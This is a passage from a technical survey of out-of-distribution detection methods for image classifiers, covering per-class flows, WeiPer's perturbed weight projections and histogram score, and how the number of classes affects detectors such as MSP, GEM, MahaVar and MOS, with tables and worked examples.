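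The table gives some of the manuscript's AUROCs on colour images, in percent.

| Classifier | ID set | OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis | Per-class flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 58.5 | 92.3 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
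| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

The 95.0% in the first row is remarkable, since MSP uses the same ten logits and reaches only 86.4%. But the figures for the other detectors come from a 2020 paper by Sastry and Oore, so they were measured on separately trained classifiers. That can matter a lot. In the manuscript's own experiment on bacterial DNA sequences, enlarging the classifier from 3.7 to 5.5 million parameters raised the flows' AUROC from 75.9% to 86.0%. A fair test would run all the detectors on the same trained network. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the flows did worse than MSP even though the difference in classifiers may have favored them.

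Using only the logits also discards almost all of the information in the 503 feature directions from which Kamoi and Kobayashi detected SVHN. Another limitation is that the detector needs a flow for every class, so ImageNet-1k requires 1,000 flows, each trained on vectors of 1,000 logits. Some later detectors use more of the logit vector without fitting a density. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest logit with the remaining ones, and *ExCeL* (Karunanayake et al., 2025) combines extreme and collective information from the logits.

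### Do unfamiliar images land near the centre?

*Hiding In A Plain Sight* also claims to prove that the logits of OOD images lie near zero, well away from the class clusters, but its proof doesn't establish this. If it were true in general, an accurate density over ID logits would be enough to detect OOD images.

Its first part concerns ID images. ReLU features are never negative, so two feature vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart, and the manuscript concludes that training pushes the logits of the wrong classes towards zero and not below it. However, the rows of W can contain negative numbers. For example, features z = (1, 0) and a row w = (−1, 1) give a logit of −1. Negative logits for wrong classes reduce the cross-entropy loss because they lower the probabilities of those classes.

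In the second part, WeiPer argues that OOD images are statistically independent of the training images, and therefore of the weights, so their logits should be small. This argument relies on the claim that the dot product of two vectors x and w with n entries is at most n − 1 times the absolute value of their covariance. The claim is false for x = w = (1, 1), where the dot product is 2 and the covariance is 0. Independence is also a poor assumption for near-OOD images, which share visual patterns with the training classes.

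In experiments, training a ResNet-34 on three CIFAR-10 classes moved their logits outwards into separate clusters, while the logits of SVHN images stayed near the centre. Of eight activation functions, ReLU and a variant called leaky ReLU separated the two groups best. OOD logits tend to be small, but a detector can't rely on this, since some CIFAR-100 images in Granz and colleagues' plot extended into a class cluster. *Position*, which argues that supervised classifiers answer the wrong question for OOD detection, gives a reason for such exceptions. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains the features it uses to tell them apart.

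### Tilting the class directions

Without the biases, each logit is a projection of z onto one row of W. WeiPer, short for weight perturbation, adds projections onto directions near those rows. For each row w, it draws a vector η of K independent standard Gaussian numbers, rescales it to δ times the length of w and adds it to w:

w̃ = w + δ‖w‖ η/‖η‖

Repeating this r times for each of the C rows gives rC directions, and each image has one projection w̃ · z per direction. Granz and colleagues used r = 100, which gives 1,000 projections per image for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for ImageNet-1k.

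In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to w. The angle between w and w̃ is therefore close to arctan δ, or 63 degrees for δ = 2. With 512 features, it typically varies by only about two degrees. A tilt of 63 degrees may sound large enough to destroy the class information, but the effect on the projection is much smaller:

w̃ · z = w · z + δ‖w‖ (η · z)/‖η‖

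The last term has mean zero and a standard deviation of δ‖w‖‖z‖/√K, which is 0.088‖w‖‖z‖ for δ = 2 and K = 512. If z is 60 degrees from w, the logit w · z is 0.5‖w‖‖z‖, almost six times the standard deviation, so the tilted projection is a moderately noisy copy of the logit.

Granz and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one class direction of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They set a very strict threshold that only the highest 5% of ID values pass. Of the CIFAR-100 images, 1.34% passed along the original direction and 0.79% along one tilted version of it. A simple way to use all the directions is to compute MSP for each of the r perturbed copies W̃₁, …, W̃ᵣ of W and take the average:

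averaged MSP = (1/r) Σₛ MSP(W̃ₛz)

This improved AUROC over ordinary MSP by 0.7 to 4.1 points in all eight comparisons (near-OOD and far-OOD images for each of four networks). The gain was largest for far-OOD images on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, where AUROC rose from 85.23% to 89.33%.

### The Cramér–Wold theorem as motivation

Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that the one-dimensional projections of a distribution, taken in every direction, determine the whole distribution. A few directions may not be enough. Suppose distribution A produces the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and distribution B produces (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Projected onto either axis, both give 1 and −1 half the time, so the axes can't distinguish them. Projected onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which is 45 degrees from each axis, A gives √2 and −√2, but B always gives 0.

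The logits are projections onto only C directions, so two groups of images could have the same distribution of logits but different distributions of features. Granz and colleagues cite Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2007), whose later version of the theorem doesn't need every direction. If the data are bounded, for example, all the directions within a cone are enough, however narrow the cone. This suggests looking at directions around the rows of W, which are most likely to carry useful information in a trained classifier.

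Granz and colleagues say they use the theorem "solely as motivation" because it has no direct implications for their detector. The theorem requires infinitely many directions, but WeiPer uses only rC. The theorem also compares the distributions of two populations, while a detector must judge one image from one feature vector. A match between one image's projections and the training average would not show that the image's features lie where training images are common.

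### A histogram for each image

The complete WeiPer score builds a density from the activations of one image. In the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the penultimate activations of most images form two groups, one near zero and one at a higher value, with few in between. The distribution of these values looks much the same for all ID images, and OOD images tend to deviate from it. Granz and colleagues therefore treat the K activations of an image as K random draws from one distribution and compare it with the average distribution for training images.

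For each image, the detector carries out these steps.

1. Divide the range of activation values into bins, usually 100, and compute the share of the image's K activations in each bin.
2. Smooth the histogram by averaging each bin with its neighbours, add a small constant ε so that no bin is empty, and rescale the shares to add up to 1.
3. Compare the result p with q, the average histogram of the training images, using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence J.
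4. Do the same for the rC projections, with their own average histogram.

The symmetric KL divergence adds up the differences between two histograms over all bins t:

J(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) = Σₜ (pₜ − qₜ) log(pₜ/qₜ)

It is zero if the histograms are identical and grows as they diverge. Written so that high values indicate ID images, the final score is

−J(features) − a · J(projections) + b · averaged MSP

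where the weights a and b are settings of the detector.

A made-up example with 20 activations and five bins shows the calculation for the features. It uses ε = 0.01, the value Granz and colleagues chose for this histogram. It skips the averaging of neighbouring bins, which would blur almost the whole histogram when there are only five bins.

| Bin | Training average | Familiar image: activations | Familiar image: contribution to J | Unfamiliar image: activations | Unfamiliar image: contribution to J |
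|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (near zero) | 0.60 | 12 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.000 | 6 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.044 | 3 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.024 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.16 | 3 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Total | 1.00 | 20 | 0.067 | 20 | 0.834 |

The unfamiliar image has no activations in bin 5, so its smoothed share there is 0.01/1.05 = 0.0095. This bin contributes (0.0095 − 0.16) × log(0.0095/0.16) = 0.425, about half of the total. Without ε, the logarithm would be infinite. The rest of the total comes mainly from bins 2 and 3, because many of this image's activations have middling values that are rare in training images.

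### Not a density over images

The methods in the earlier sections estimate p(z), the density of images at a point in feature space. WeiPer's histograms instead describe how the values computed for one image are distributed, without recording which feature produced each value. The feature vectors (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3) have the same histogram even if the first is typical of cats and no training image has produced the second. An image that activates a new combination of features therefore has a typical feature histogram as long as it activates the usual number of features at the usual strengths.

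In exchange, WeiPer avoids the dimensionality problem that affects nearest-neighbour methods. More features make p(z) harder to estimate, but they give WeiPer more values for a one-dimensional histogram. Granz and colleagues expect the method to work best on networks with many penultimate features, though they have not tested this directly.

The feature histogram also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the feature space and W together changes the histogram but leaves every logit and Mahalanobis distance unchanged. For example, a 45° rotation can turn the vector (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Neural collapse can't explain why ID images share a histogram, because its four properties also hold after any rotation. The explanation must involve the individual features, and ReLU is an obvious candidate because it acts on each feature separately and sets many to zero.

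Pooling removes most of the information about direction that the projections recover. Since η is equally likely to point in any direction, the distribution of w̃ · z over many draws depends only on the logit w · z and the lengths of w and z. With a large r, the pooled histogram can therefore add only the feature norm ‖z‖ to the information already in an image's logits. The same holds for the averaged MSP, which amounts to applying softmax to noisy logits, where the noise grows with the norm. If two confidently labelled images have the same logits, the one with the longer feature vector will tend to get the lower average, so the detector is crudely sensitive to activity in directions that do not affect the logits.

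### Ablations

Granz and colleagues removed the averaged MSP from the score and then also replaced the tilted directions with random ones unrelated to W. The table gives AUROCs in percent for the OpenOOD ResNet-18 networks.

| Version | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete score | 90.54 | 93.12 | 81.37 | 79.01 |
| Without averaged MSP | 90.53 | 93.15 | 76.68 | 68.95 |
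| Random directions, without averaged MSP | 69.62 | 75.83 | 70.68 | 67.23 |

On CIFAR-10, the averaged MSP makes no real difference, so the histograms alone account for the result. But the detector depends heavily on the averaged MSP on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

Granz and colleagues conclude from the last row that the class directions are necessary, which is certainly true for this score. If g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the projection g · z follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖z‖², whatever the direction of z. A histogram of many such projections therefore reveals only the feature norm. The poor results don't rule out information about OOD images in other directions of feature space, because pooling the projections would have hidden it.

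The size of the tilt matters less than one might expect. The histogram score worked best at about δ = 2 and the averaged MSP at about δ = 4, a tilt of 76 degrees. Increasing r improved median performance and reduced the variation between random draws, so the main reason to use fewer directions is to save memory and time.

Two of the paper's broader claims do not match its own results. It claims that combining WeiPer with ReAct consistently outperforms ordinary ReAct, but the combination does so in only five of eight comparisons. According to the introduction, the complete score beats all other detectors on two of eight benchmarks, but according to the results section it wins on three and is best on every near-OOD benchmark. By the reported AUROCs, it wins on two, near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50. For near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours score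 slightly higher, at 90.64%.

### Settings to tune

WeiPer has seven settings: r, δ, the number of bins, the two weights and the widths of the two smoothing windows. Granz and colleagues fixed r at 100 and tuned the other six for each network. They also fixed the two values of ε (0.01 for the features and 0.025 for the projections), although they suspect tuning them would help.

The tuning used OpenOOD's validation images, including the OOD ones. The comparison with other detectors is therefore fair, but a developer would need suitable OOD images to tune the method. The search is also large, since the listed values allow 3,600 combinations. Granz and colleagues report that processing the data once takes 18 seconds for CIFAR-10 and up to ten minutes for ImageNet-1k, so trying every combination would take 18 hours on CIFAR-10 and up to 25 days on ImageNet-1k.

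The paper describes the settings as easy to optimize because most have a single best value within the search range. But performance is sensitive to the smoothing widths, and a poor choice for the feature histogram could lower AUROC by more than 20 points. The selected values also often lie at the edge of the search range, so better values may lie outside it. For the ResNet-50, the selected settings include the largest tilt available (δ = 2.4) and the widest window for the features, which averages over 40 of the 100 bins.

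Such a wide window changes what the divergence measures, because the detector smooths the histogram of the new image but not the training average. An image whose histogram matched the average exactly before smoothing would still get a divergence above zero. The score can still rank images well, but its absolute value is a poor measure of how typical an image is.

### Memory, time and training images

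For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, the rC directions are 100,000 vectors of 2,048 numbers, which take up about 0.8 GB at four bytes per number. Granz and colleagues measured the main memory and time that four detectors used on ImageNet-1k.

| Detector | Setup memory (MiB) | Scoring memory (MiB) | Setup time (s) | Scoring time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeiPer | 1,464 | 121 | 1,975 | 882 |
| Nearest neighbours | 31,745 | 19 | 1,599 | 14,507 |
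| Relative Mahalanobis | 14,965 | 13 | 1,632 | 1,168 |
| ViM | 13,025 | 7 | 1,636 | 273 |

ViM combines the logits with the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main principal components. WeiPer used the most memory for scoring but by far the least for setup, because it keeps only average histograms, not the training features. It was also 16 times as fast as nearest neighbours, although the fast search library that Sun and colleagues used would narrow that gap. The memory measurements don't include the graphics card's memory, where an implementation might store the perturbed weights.

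For the main ImageNet-1k results, Granz and colleagues used 300,000 training images, 300 per class. In a separate test with r = 50, the near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 rose from 69.46% with 1,000 images to 77.61% with 50,000 and 80.29% with a million. This gain is surprising for a one-dimensional histogram, because 1,000 images already yield about two million activations and 50 million projections. The rarest bins may explain it, since they fill slowly and the logarithm in J is very sensitive to small errors where the average histogram is close to zero.

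### The weak result on ViT-B/16

On ImageNet-1k, WeiPer does much better with a ResNet-50 than with a ViT-B/16. The AUROCs below are percentages.

| Score | ResNet-50, near-OOD | ResNet-50, far-OOD | ViT-B/16, near-OOD | ViT-B/16, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 73.52 | 86.04 |
| Averaged MSP | 77.68 | 89.33 | 74.82 | 89.15 |
| Complete WeiPer score | 80.05 | 95.54 | 75.00 | 90.32 |
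| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 76.99 | 86.38 | 80.09 | 92.60 |

Averaging MSP over the tilted directions helps both networks by similar amounts. The difference between the networks comes from the histograms, which add 2.4 near-OOD points and 6.2 far-OOD points on the ResNet-50 but only 0.2 and 1.2 on the ViT. The relative Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern and beats WeiPer by five near-OOD points on the ViT.

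Granz and colleagues suspect the cause is that the ViT has few features relative to its number of classes. Some features may have to represent several classes at once, which would make the histograms noisier.

The type of feature may also matter. The penultimate features of a ResNet are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative and many are close to zero. A standard ViT has no ReLU at that point and instead applies layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each image's activations to mean 0 and variance 1 before making learned adjustments to each feature. This would remove much of the variation in the overall level and spread of activations that a pooled histogram can detect. A larger vision transformer, ViT-L/16, has 1,024 features and the same kind of normalization, so running WeiPer on it would help separate the two explanations.

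## One target class against many: the effect of the number of classes

Most of the detectors described so far do worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Both sets have 50,000 training images of the same size, so the number of classes is an obvious possible cause. With more classes, an image's own class supplies a smaller part of the classifier's output, and an unfamiliar image has more classes it might resemble. Both effects are real, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and the results on ImageNet-1k don't fit a simple rule that more classes make detection worse.

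### The class ratio

In a single-label classifier with C classes, the class ratio is the ratio of target to non-target classes, 1:(C − 1). The target class is the one an image belongs to, or the one the classifier assigns it to. It accounts for only one of the image's C logits, a share of 1/C.

The effect of the number of classes, C, depends on how a detector uses the logits. MSP selects the largest one, however many there are. WeiPer's histogram pools all of an image's projections with equal weight, so a single high value counts for less as C grows.

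A histogram with only two bins shows the size of the effect. The first bin is for the high values typical of a target class, and the second is for everything else. An ID image has a share of 1/C in the first bin. Suppose that an OOD image, after some smoothing, has a share of 0.001 there. The KL divergence of the ID histogram p from the OOD histogram q is then

KL(p‖q) = (1/C) log((1/C)/0.001) + (1 − 1/C) log((1 − 1/C)/0.999)

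| Training set | Class ratio | Target's share of the logits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1:9 | 10% | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1:99 | 1% | 0.014 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1:999 | 0.1% | 0 |

The last value is exactly zero because the two histograms are identical. This is partly due to the choice of 0.001, but a share of 0.0001 would raise the divergence for 1,000 classes only to 0.0014. WeiPer's tilted directions don't change the proportions either. With 100 perturbed copies of the weights, every image has 100 projections for its target class, compared with 900 for the other classes on CIFAR-10 and 99,900 on ImageNet-1k.

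WeiPer adds a small constant to each bin of an image's histogram, which can make OOD images even harder to detect when there are many classes. In the two-bin example with ten classes, adding 0.025 to each bin and rescaling gives a symmetric divergence from the ID average of 0.111 for the OOD image and 0.004 for the ID image. With 100 classes, the ID image has the larger divergence, 0.029 compared with 0.014 for the OOD image, because the constant is larger than the target's whole share. WeiPer uses 80 or 100 bins, depending on the network, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but the example shows that smoothing can easily hide a cluster that holds 1% of the values.

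A small share doesn't necessarily make the target cluster invisible, since it can still stand apart from the rest. Suppose that target and non-target projections follow Gaussians with the same standard deviation, with centres d standard deviations apart. At the centre of the target cluster, the target values outnumber the others if

d > √(2 log(C − 1))

This requires a separation of 2.1 standard deviations for 10 classes, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 multiplies the number of non-target classes by 111, but the clusters only need to be 1.8 times as far apart. A network that separates its classes well could easily provide the extra distance.

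### Where the clusters are visible

Granz and colleagues plotted histograms of activations and tilted projections for all their training sets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used ResNet-18 networks trained for 300 epochs, with each dataset serving as the OOD set for the other. On CIFAR-10, the target cluster is clearly visible in the projections, as is the cluster of strongly activated features in the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-100, both clusters merge into the larger cluster near them, "probably because of the lower class to non-class ratio". On both datasets, OOD values still seem to reach the upper range less often than ID values.

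The class ratio is a reasonable explanation for the projections but a weaker one for the activations. A ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate features whether it has 10 classes or 100, and no feature belongs to a single target class. If the cluster of strong activations disappears too, the network must be using its features differently. It may represent 100 classes with many combinations of moderately active features, whereas with 10 classes, each class can have its own set of strongly active features.

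In the ImageNet-1k plots, with SSB-hard as the OOD set, the target cluster is distinguishable for the ViT-B/16 but not for the ResNet-50. Both networks have a class ratio of 1:999, so the ratio alone can't explain the difference. A larger gap between target and non-target projections in the ViT-B/16, relative to their spread, would be enough to explain it.

A visible cluster does not guarantee good detection either. WeiPer works much better on the ResNet-50, where the clusters merge, than on the ViT. Granz and colleagues note that the ID and OOD histograms of the ImageNet networks still differ among the higher activations, and suggest this may be why methods that clip or reshape activations do well on ImageNet. A histogram can show such a difference in its tail without having a separate peak there.

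The weights selected on validation images follow a similar pattern. WeiPer's score gives the feature histogram a weight of 1, the projection histogram a weight of a, and the averaged MSP a weight of b.

| Training set and network | Class ratio | a (projections) | b (averaged MSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1:9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1:99 | 0.1 | 1 |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | 1:999 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
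| ImageNet-1k, ViT-B/16 | 1:999 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the search chose the smallest available weight for the projections. Without the averaged MSP, the near-OOD AUROC was 76.68%, well below the 80.27% of ordinary MSP alone. If the other weights stayed the same in that test, the projections contributed little to the score, so the feature histogram may account for most of the shortfall. The histograms added practically nothing to the averaged MSP, which reached 81.32% alone and 81.37% in the complete score. For far-OOD images, the averaged MSP did better alone, at 79.95% compared with 79.01% for the complete score.

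From 10 classes to 100, the weights change as expected from the class ratio. With 1,000 classes, the projections should be even less useful, but their weight returns to 2.5. The weights aren't strictly comparable, because the smoothing also differs between networks and affects the size of each divergence. Even so, on ImageNet-1k the projection histograms clearly contain information that the two-bin example leaves out.

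Part of the reason may be that some non-target classes resemble the target more than others do. ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a photograph of a beagle probably raises the logits of many of them. Perhaps several per cent of its logits would then fall in the upper range of the histogram, rather than the 0.1% expected from the class ratio. An OOD image that resembles nothing in particular would lack these extra high values.

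### More classes, more chances to resemble one

The number of classes could matter in ways other than pooling. Morteza and Li studied its effect on GEM, which sums a Gaussian density over all classes. Their model places C class means at a distance r from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another, and centres the OOD data at the origin. Each class and the OOD data have variance 1 in each of K dimensions.

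Their Proposition 2 gives the difference between the average scores of ID and OOD images, using the sum itself and not its logarithm. If an image comes from a Gaussian centred at a distance γ from a class mean, that class contributes on average

A(γ) = 2^(−K/2) exp(−γ²/4)

An ID image comes from a Gaussian centred on its own class mean, √2·r from each of the other C − 1 means. An OOD image's Gaussian is at a distance r from all C means. Dropping the constant factor 2^(−K/2), the gap between the averages is therefore

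1 − exp(−r²/4) + (C − 1)[exp(−r²/2) − exp(−r²/4)]

The expression in square brackets is negative, so each additional class reduces the gap. Morteza and Li conclude that GEM performs worse with more classes. The size of the reduction depends very strongly on r.

| Distance r | Gap with 10 classes | Gap with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At r = 4, the gap is negative for 56 or more classes, meaning that the average OOD image has a higher score than the average ID image. At r = 10, going from 10 classes to 100 changes the gap by only about one part in a billion. Yet when Morteza and Li simulated this case with 512 dimensions, the FPR95 rose over the same range.

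These results are compatible because a gap in average scores doesn't determine detection error. AUROC and FPR95 depend on how a detector ranks images, whereas an average can depend on a few extreme scores. Here, the squared distance from an ID image to its own class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. GEM's score falls exponentially with half this squared distance, so images with a squared distance of about 256 dominate the average score. Fewer than one ID image in 10²¹ would be that close to its class mean, so no benchmark would include one.

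The gap can be misleading. With ten classes, it rises only from 0.82 at r = 4 to 1.00 at r = 10, but a normal approximation gives an AUROC of about 53% at r = 4, barely better than guessing, and about 93% at r = 10.

A direct look at the distances explains why more classes hurt at r = 10. For an OOD image with features z, the squared distance to class mean i is

‖z − μᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² + r² − 2r gᵢ

where gᵢ is the component of z in the direction of that mean. These components are independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the nearest class is the one with the largest gᵢ. The largest of ten such numbers is 1.54 on average, and the largest of 100 is 2.51. OOD images are therefore farther from their nearest class than ID images by 100 − 20 × 1.54 = 69 on average with ten classes, but only 50 with 100. By the same kind of approximation, FPR95 rises from about 33% to 56%.

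This effect comes from the number of classes alone. The class means are 14 standard deviations apart, so a classifier would almost never confuse two classes, whether there are 10 or 100. The model also has a fixed feature dimension, and the score uses the true means and covariance, so a shortage of training images cannot cause the effect. Morteza and Li found that the disadvantage of 100 classes disappears when the OOD data are very far from all the class means, because r² eventually outgrows 2r times the largest gᵢ.

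The model pessimistically assumes that every new class is as close to the OOD data as the existing ones. Adding a hundred furniture classes to an animal classifier, for example, would probably not bring an unfamiliar bird much closer to a training class.

### Why MahaVar still works with 1,000 classes

MahaVar adds the variance of an image's distances to the C class means to its Mahalanobis score, so at first glance it should suffer from the same dilution as a pooled histogram. In the ideal case, an ID image is at a squared distance of 0 from its own class mean and at the same squared distance D from all the others. The average of these values is D(C − 1)/C, and the average of their squares is D²(C − 1)/C. The variance is therefore

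D²(C − 1)/C − D²(C − 1)²/C² = D²(C − 1)/C²

which agrees with the limit that Kim and Yoon derive for fully collapsed classes. It is 0.09D² for ten classes but only 0.001D² for 1,000. If MahaVar relied on the absolute size of this number, it should be nearly useless on ImageNet-1k.

Dilution affects the variance of ID and OOD images equally, so it does not change how they rank. For evenly spread class means, the variance is proportional to the squared length of the part of z − μ that lies in the directions separating the classes. An OOD image halfway between the overall mean and a class mean therefore has a quarter of the variance of an image at the class mean, whether there are 10 classes or 1,000. The weight α can compensate for the smaller values. For example, if D = 1,000 in squared Mahalanobis units, the variance for 1,000 classes is about 999, and α = 0.05 makes its contribution about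 50, close to the 64 units by which the squared distances of Gaussian ID images typically vary when K = 2,048.

The number of classes may still matter because it affects how many directions the class means span. On average, a fraction (C − 1)/K of a random feature-space direction's squared length lies in that span. If OOD features pointed in random directions, this fraction would determine how much lower their variance could be. The table compares this fraction with MahaVar's gains over Mahalanobis++, averaged over all OOD sets.

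| Training set and network | Ideal ID variance | Share of a random direction | AUROC gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.0900D² | 2% | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.0099D² | 19% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | 0.0010D² | 49% | 1.19 |
| ImageNet-1k, Swin-B | 0.0010D² | 98% | 1.20 |
| ImageNet-1k, ViT-B | 0.0010D² | 100% | 0.30 |

The gain doesn't follow the ideal variance. It is second smallest on CIFAR-10, where the variance is largest. The order is different for FPR95, which falls by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon suggest that the method helps most when the network has at least about as many features as classes. The ViT-B fits this rule, but it is based on three ImageNet networks, and the share of a random direction can't explain why the Swin-B gains as much as the ResNet-50.

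Kim and Yoon also prove that ID images have a higher variance than an OOD image that is nearly at right angles to every class mean. The permitted cosine is at most 1/√(C − 1), which is 0.33 for 10 classes and 0.03 for 1,000. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a class mean exceeds 0.03 for roughly 150 of 1,000 classes, so almost no OOD image could meet the condition on ImageNet-1k. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It depends only on the class mean most closely aligned with the image, while the variance depends on all of them.

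One of their ablations tests dilution fairly directly. They computed the variance using only the distances to the nearest classes, and varied how many to include. Keeping the nearest ten would restore a ratio of one target class to nine others. Performance generally improved as they included more classes, and was best with all 1,000 on the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B, and with 500 on the ViT-B. If the many distant classes merely diluted the signal, leaving them out should have helped.

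### ImageNet with 50 to 1,000 classes

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k differ in many ways besides the number of classes. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) varied the number of classes within ImageNet. It drew random subsets of 50 to 1,000 classes, trained a classifier on each with 700 images per class, and tested it on four OOD sets: plants from iNaturalist, outdoor scenes from SUN and Places, and Textures. The average FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

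They then repeated the experiment with the total fixed at 35,000 training images, which leaves 700 per class for 50 classes but 35 for 1,000. On iNaturalist, MSP's FPR95 rose by 56.7 points between the smallest and the largest number of classes, compared with 42.3 points when every class had 700 images. Both versions start with the same number of images per class, so the shortage of images accounts for roughly 14 of the 56.7 points, apart from chance differences between the subsets. On Places, the FPR95 rose from 14.45% to 88.02% when the total was fixed.

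This is strong evidence that adding classes makes detection harder for MSP, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the class ratio, because a larger subset is also more likely to contain a class that resembles a given OOD image. A random subset of 50 classes has only a 5% chance of including any particular ImageNet class. The full set includes lakeside and seashore, and the OOD scenes include ponds, rivers and oceans, so the same photograph of a pond can be far-OOD for the classifier with 50 classes and near-OOD for the one with 1,000.

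The networks also had an unusual advantage on the small subsets, because Huang and Li used feature extractors pretrained on all of ImageNet-1k and, in their main experiments, trained only the final layer. A 50-class classifier therefore used features already trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. A network trained from scratch on the same 50 classes might do considerably worse than 17.34%.

### Grouping the classes

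Huang and Li's remedy is to divide the classes into groups of similar ones, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has its own softmax and an additional class called "others". During training, an image of a beagle has the label "beagle" in the animal group and "others" in all the remaining groups. An OOD image should belong to "others" everywhere, so the detector uses the smallest of these probabilities:

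MOS = −min over groups of p(others)

If the probabilities of "others" in three groups are 0.05, 0.98 and 0.99, the smallest is 0.05 and the image clearly belongs to the first group. If they are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97, the smallest is 0.90, so the detector would probably flag the image as out-of-distribution. MOS doesn't estimate a density, and it requires training the final layer with a new loss, but it helps explain what goes wrong when there are many classes.

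With ImageNet's eight top-level categories as groups, MOS had an average FPR95 of 39.97% on ImageNet-1k, compared with 76.96% for MSP on the same pretrained network. Classification accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 75.16% against 75.20%. MOS was also far less sensitive to the number of classes. With 700 images per class, its FPR95 on iNaturalist rose by only 4.8 points between 50 and 1,000 classes. But when the total number of images was fixed, its FPR95 on Places rose by 38.7 points.

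If the improvement came simply from having fewer classes in each softmax, any division of the classes should work, and smaller groups should work better. Huang and Li tested both predictions. They compared ImageNet's taxonomy with random groups and with groups formed by clustering the class means in feature space. The figures are average FPR95s, in percent.

| Number of groups | Taxonomy | Feature clusters | Random |
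|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.81 | 53.11 | 66.40 |
| 8 | 39.97 | 58.81 | 68.27 |
| 36 | 42.33 | 66.98 | 66.96 |
| 225 | 67.84 | 71.53 | 75.90 |
| 789 | 81.42 | 78.48 | 80.94 |

Eight random groups of 125 classes improve on MSP by only 8.7 points, while eight meaningful groups improve on it by 37 points. Some of the gain from random groups may come from training the "others" class rather than from group size. With 789 groups, most contain a single class plus "others", which is the most favourable ratio, but the results are worse than those of MSP. More groups give an OOD image more chances to receive a low probability of "others" in at least one group, just as more classes did in Morteza and Li's model.

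The success of the taxonomy suggests that similarity between classes is a large part of the problem for MSP. If a dog could equally well be one of four breeds, its MSP is at most 0.25, although it is obviously a dog. An OOD image that resembles one isolated class can easily score higher. Confusion between breeds within the animal group doesn't matter, because the detector only checks whether the image belongs to the group.

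Feature-density detectors should be less vulnerable to this fault. An image between two overlapping breeds lies in a region where training images are common, so its density is high even if its label is uncertain. But these detectors can have other problems when there are many classes. On Huang and Li's network, the Mahalanobis detector had an average FPR95 of 81.69% with all 1,000 classes, worse than MSP. Huang and Li plotted the effect of the number of classes only for MSP and MOS, so the steep rise in their experiment is weak evidence of how density detectors would respond.

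### Accuracy, images and features

Detection on the shared benchmark does not get steadily worse as the number of classes grows. For far-OOD images, MSP has an AUROC of 90.7% on CIFAR-10, 77.8% on CIFAR-100 and 85.2% on ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50. WeiPer's AUROCs are 93.1%, 79.0% and 95.5%. Both detectors do better with 1,000 classes than with 100, but the OOD sets and image sizes differ, so this isn't a fair test of the class ratio. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 isn't a fair test either. The networks on the benchmark differ in at least two other ways.

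| Training set and network | Class ratio | Training images per class | Features per class (K/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1:9 | 5,000 | 51 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1:99 | 500 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | 1:999 | about 1,200 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-1k, ViT-B/16 | 1:999 | about 1,200 | 0.8 |

CIFAR-100 has the fewest images per class, which may help explain why it often gives the worst results. With fewer images, both the features and the estimates of class means and covariances become less reliable. The number of features per class falls steadily down the table, and Granz and colleagues suspect that having so few causes WeiPer's weak results on the ViT. This can't be the main cause of poor far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, because the ResNet-50 has even fewer features per class.

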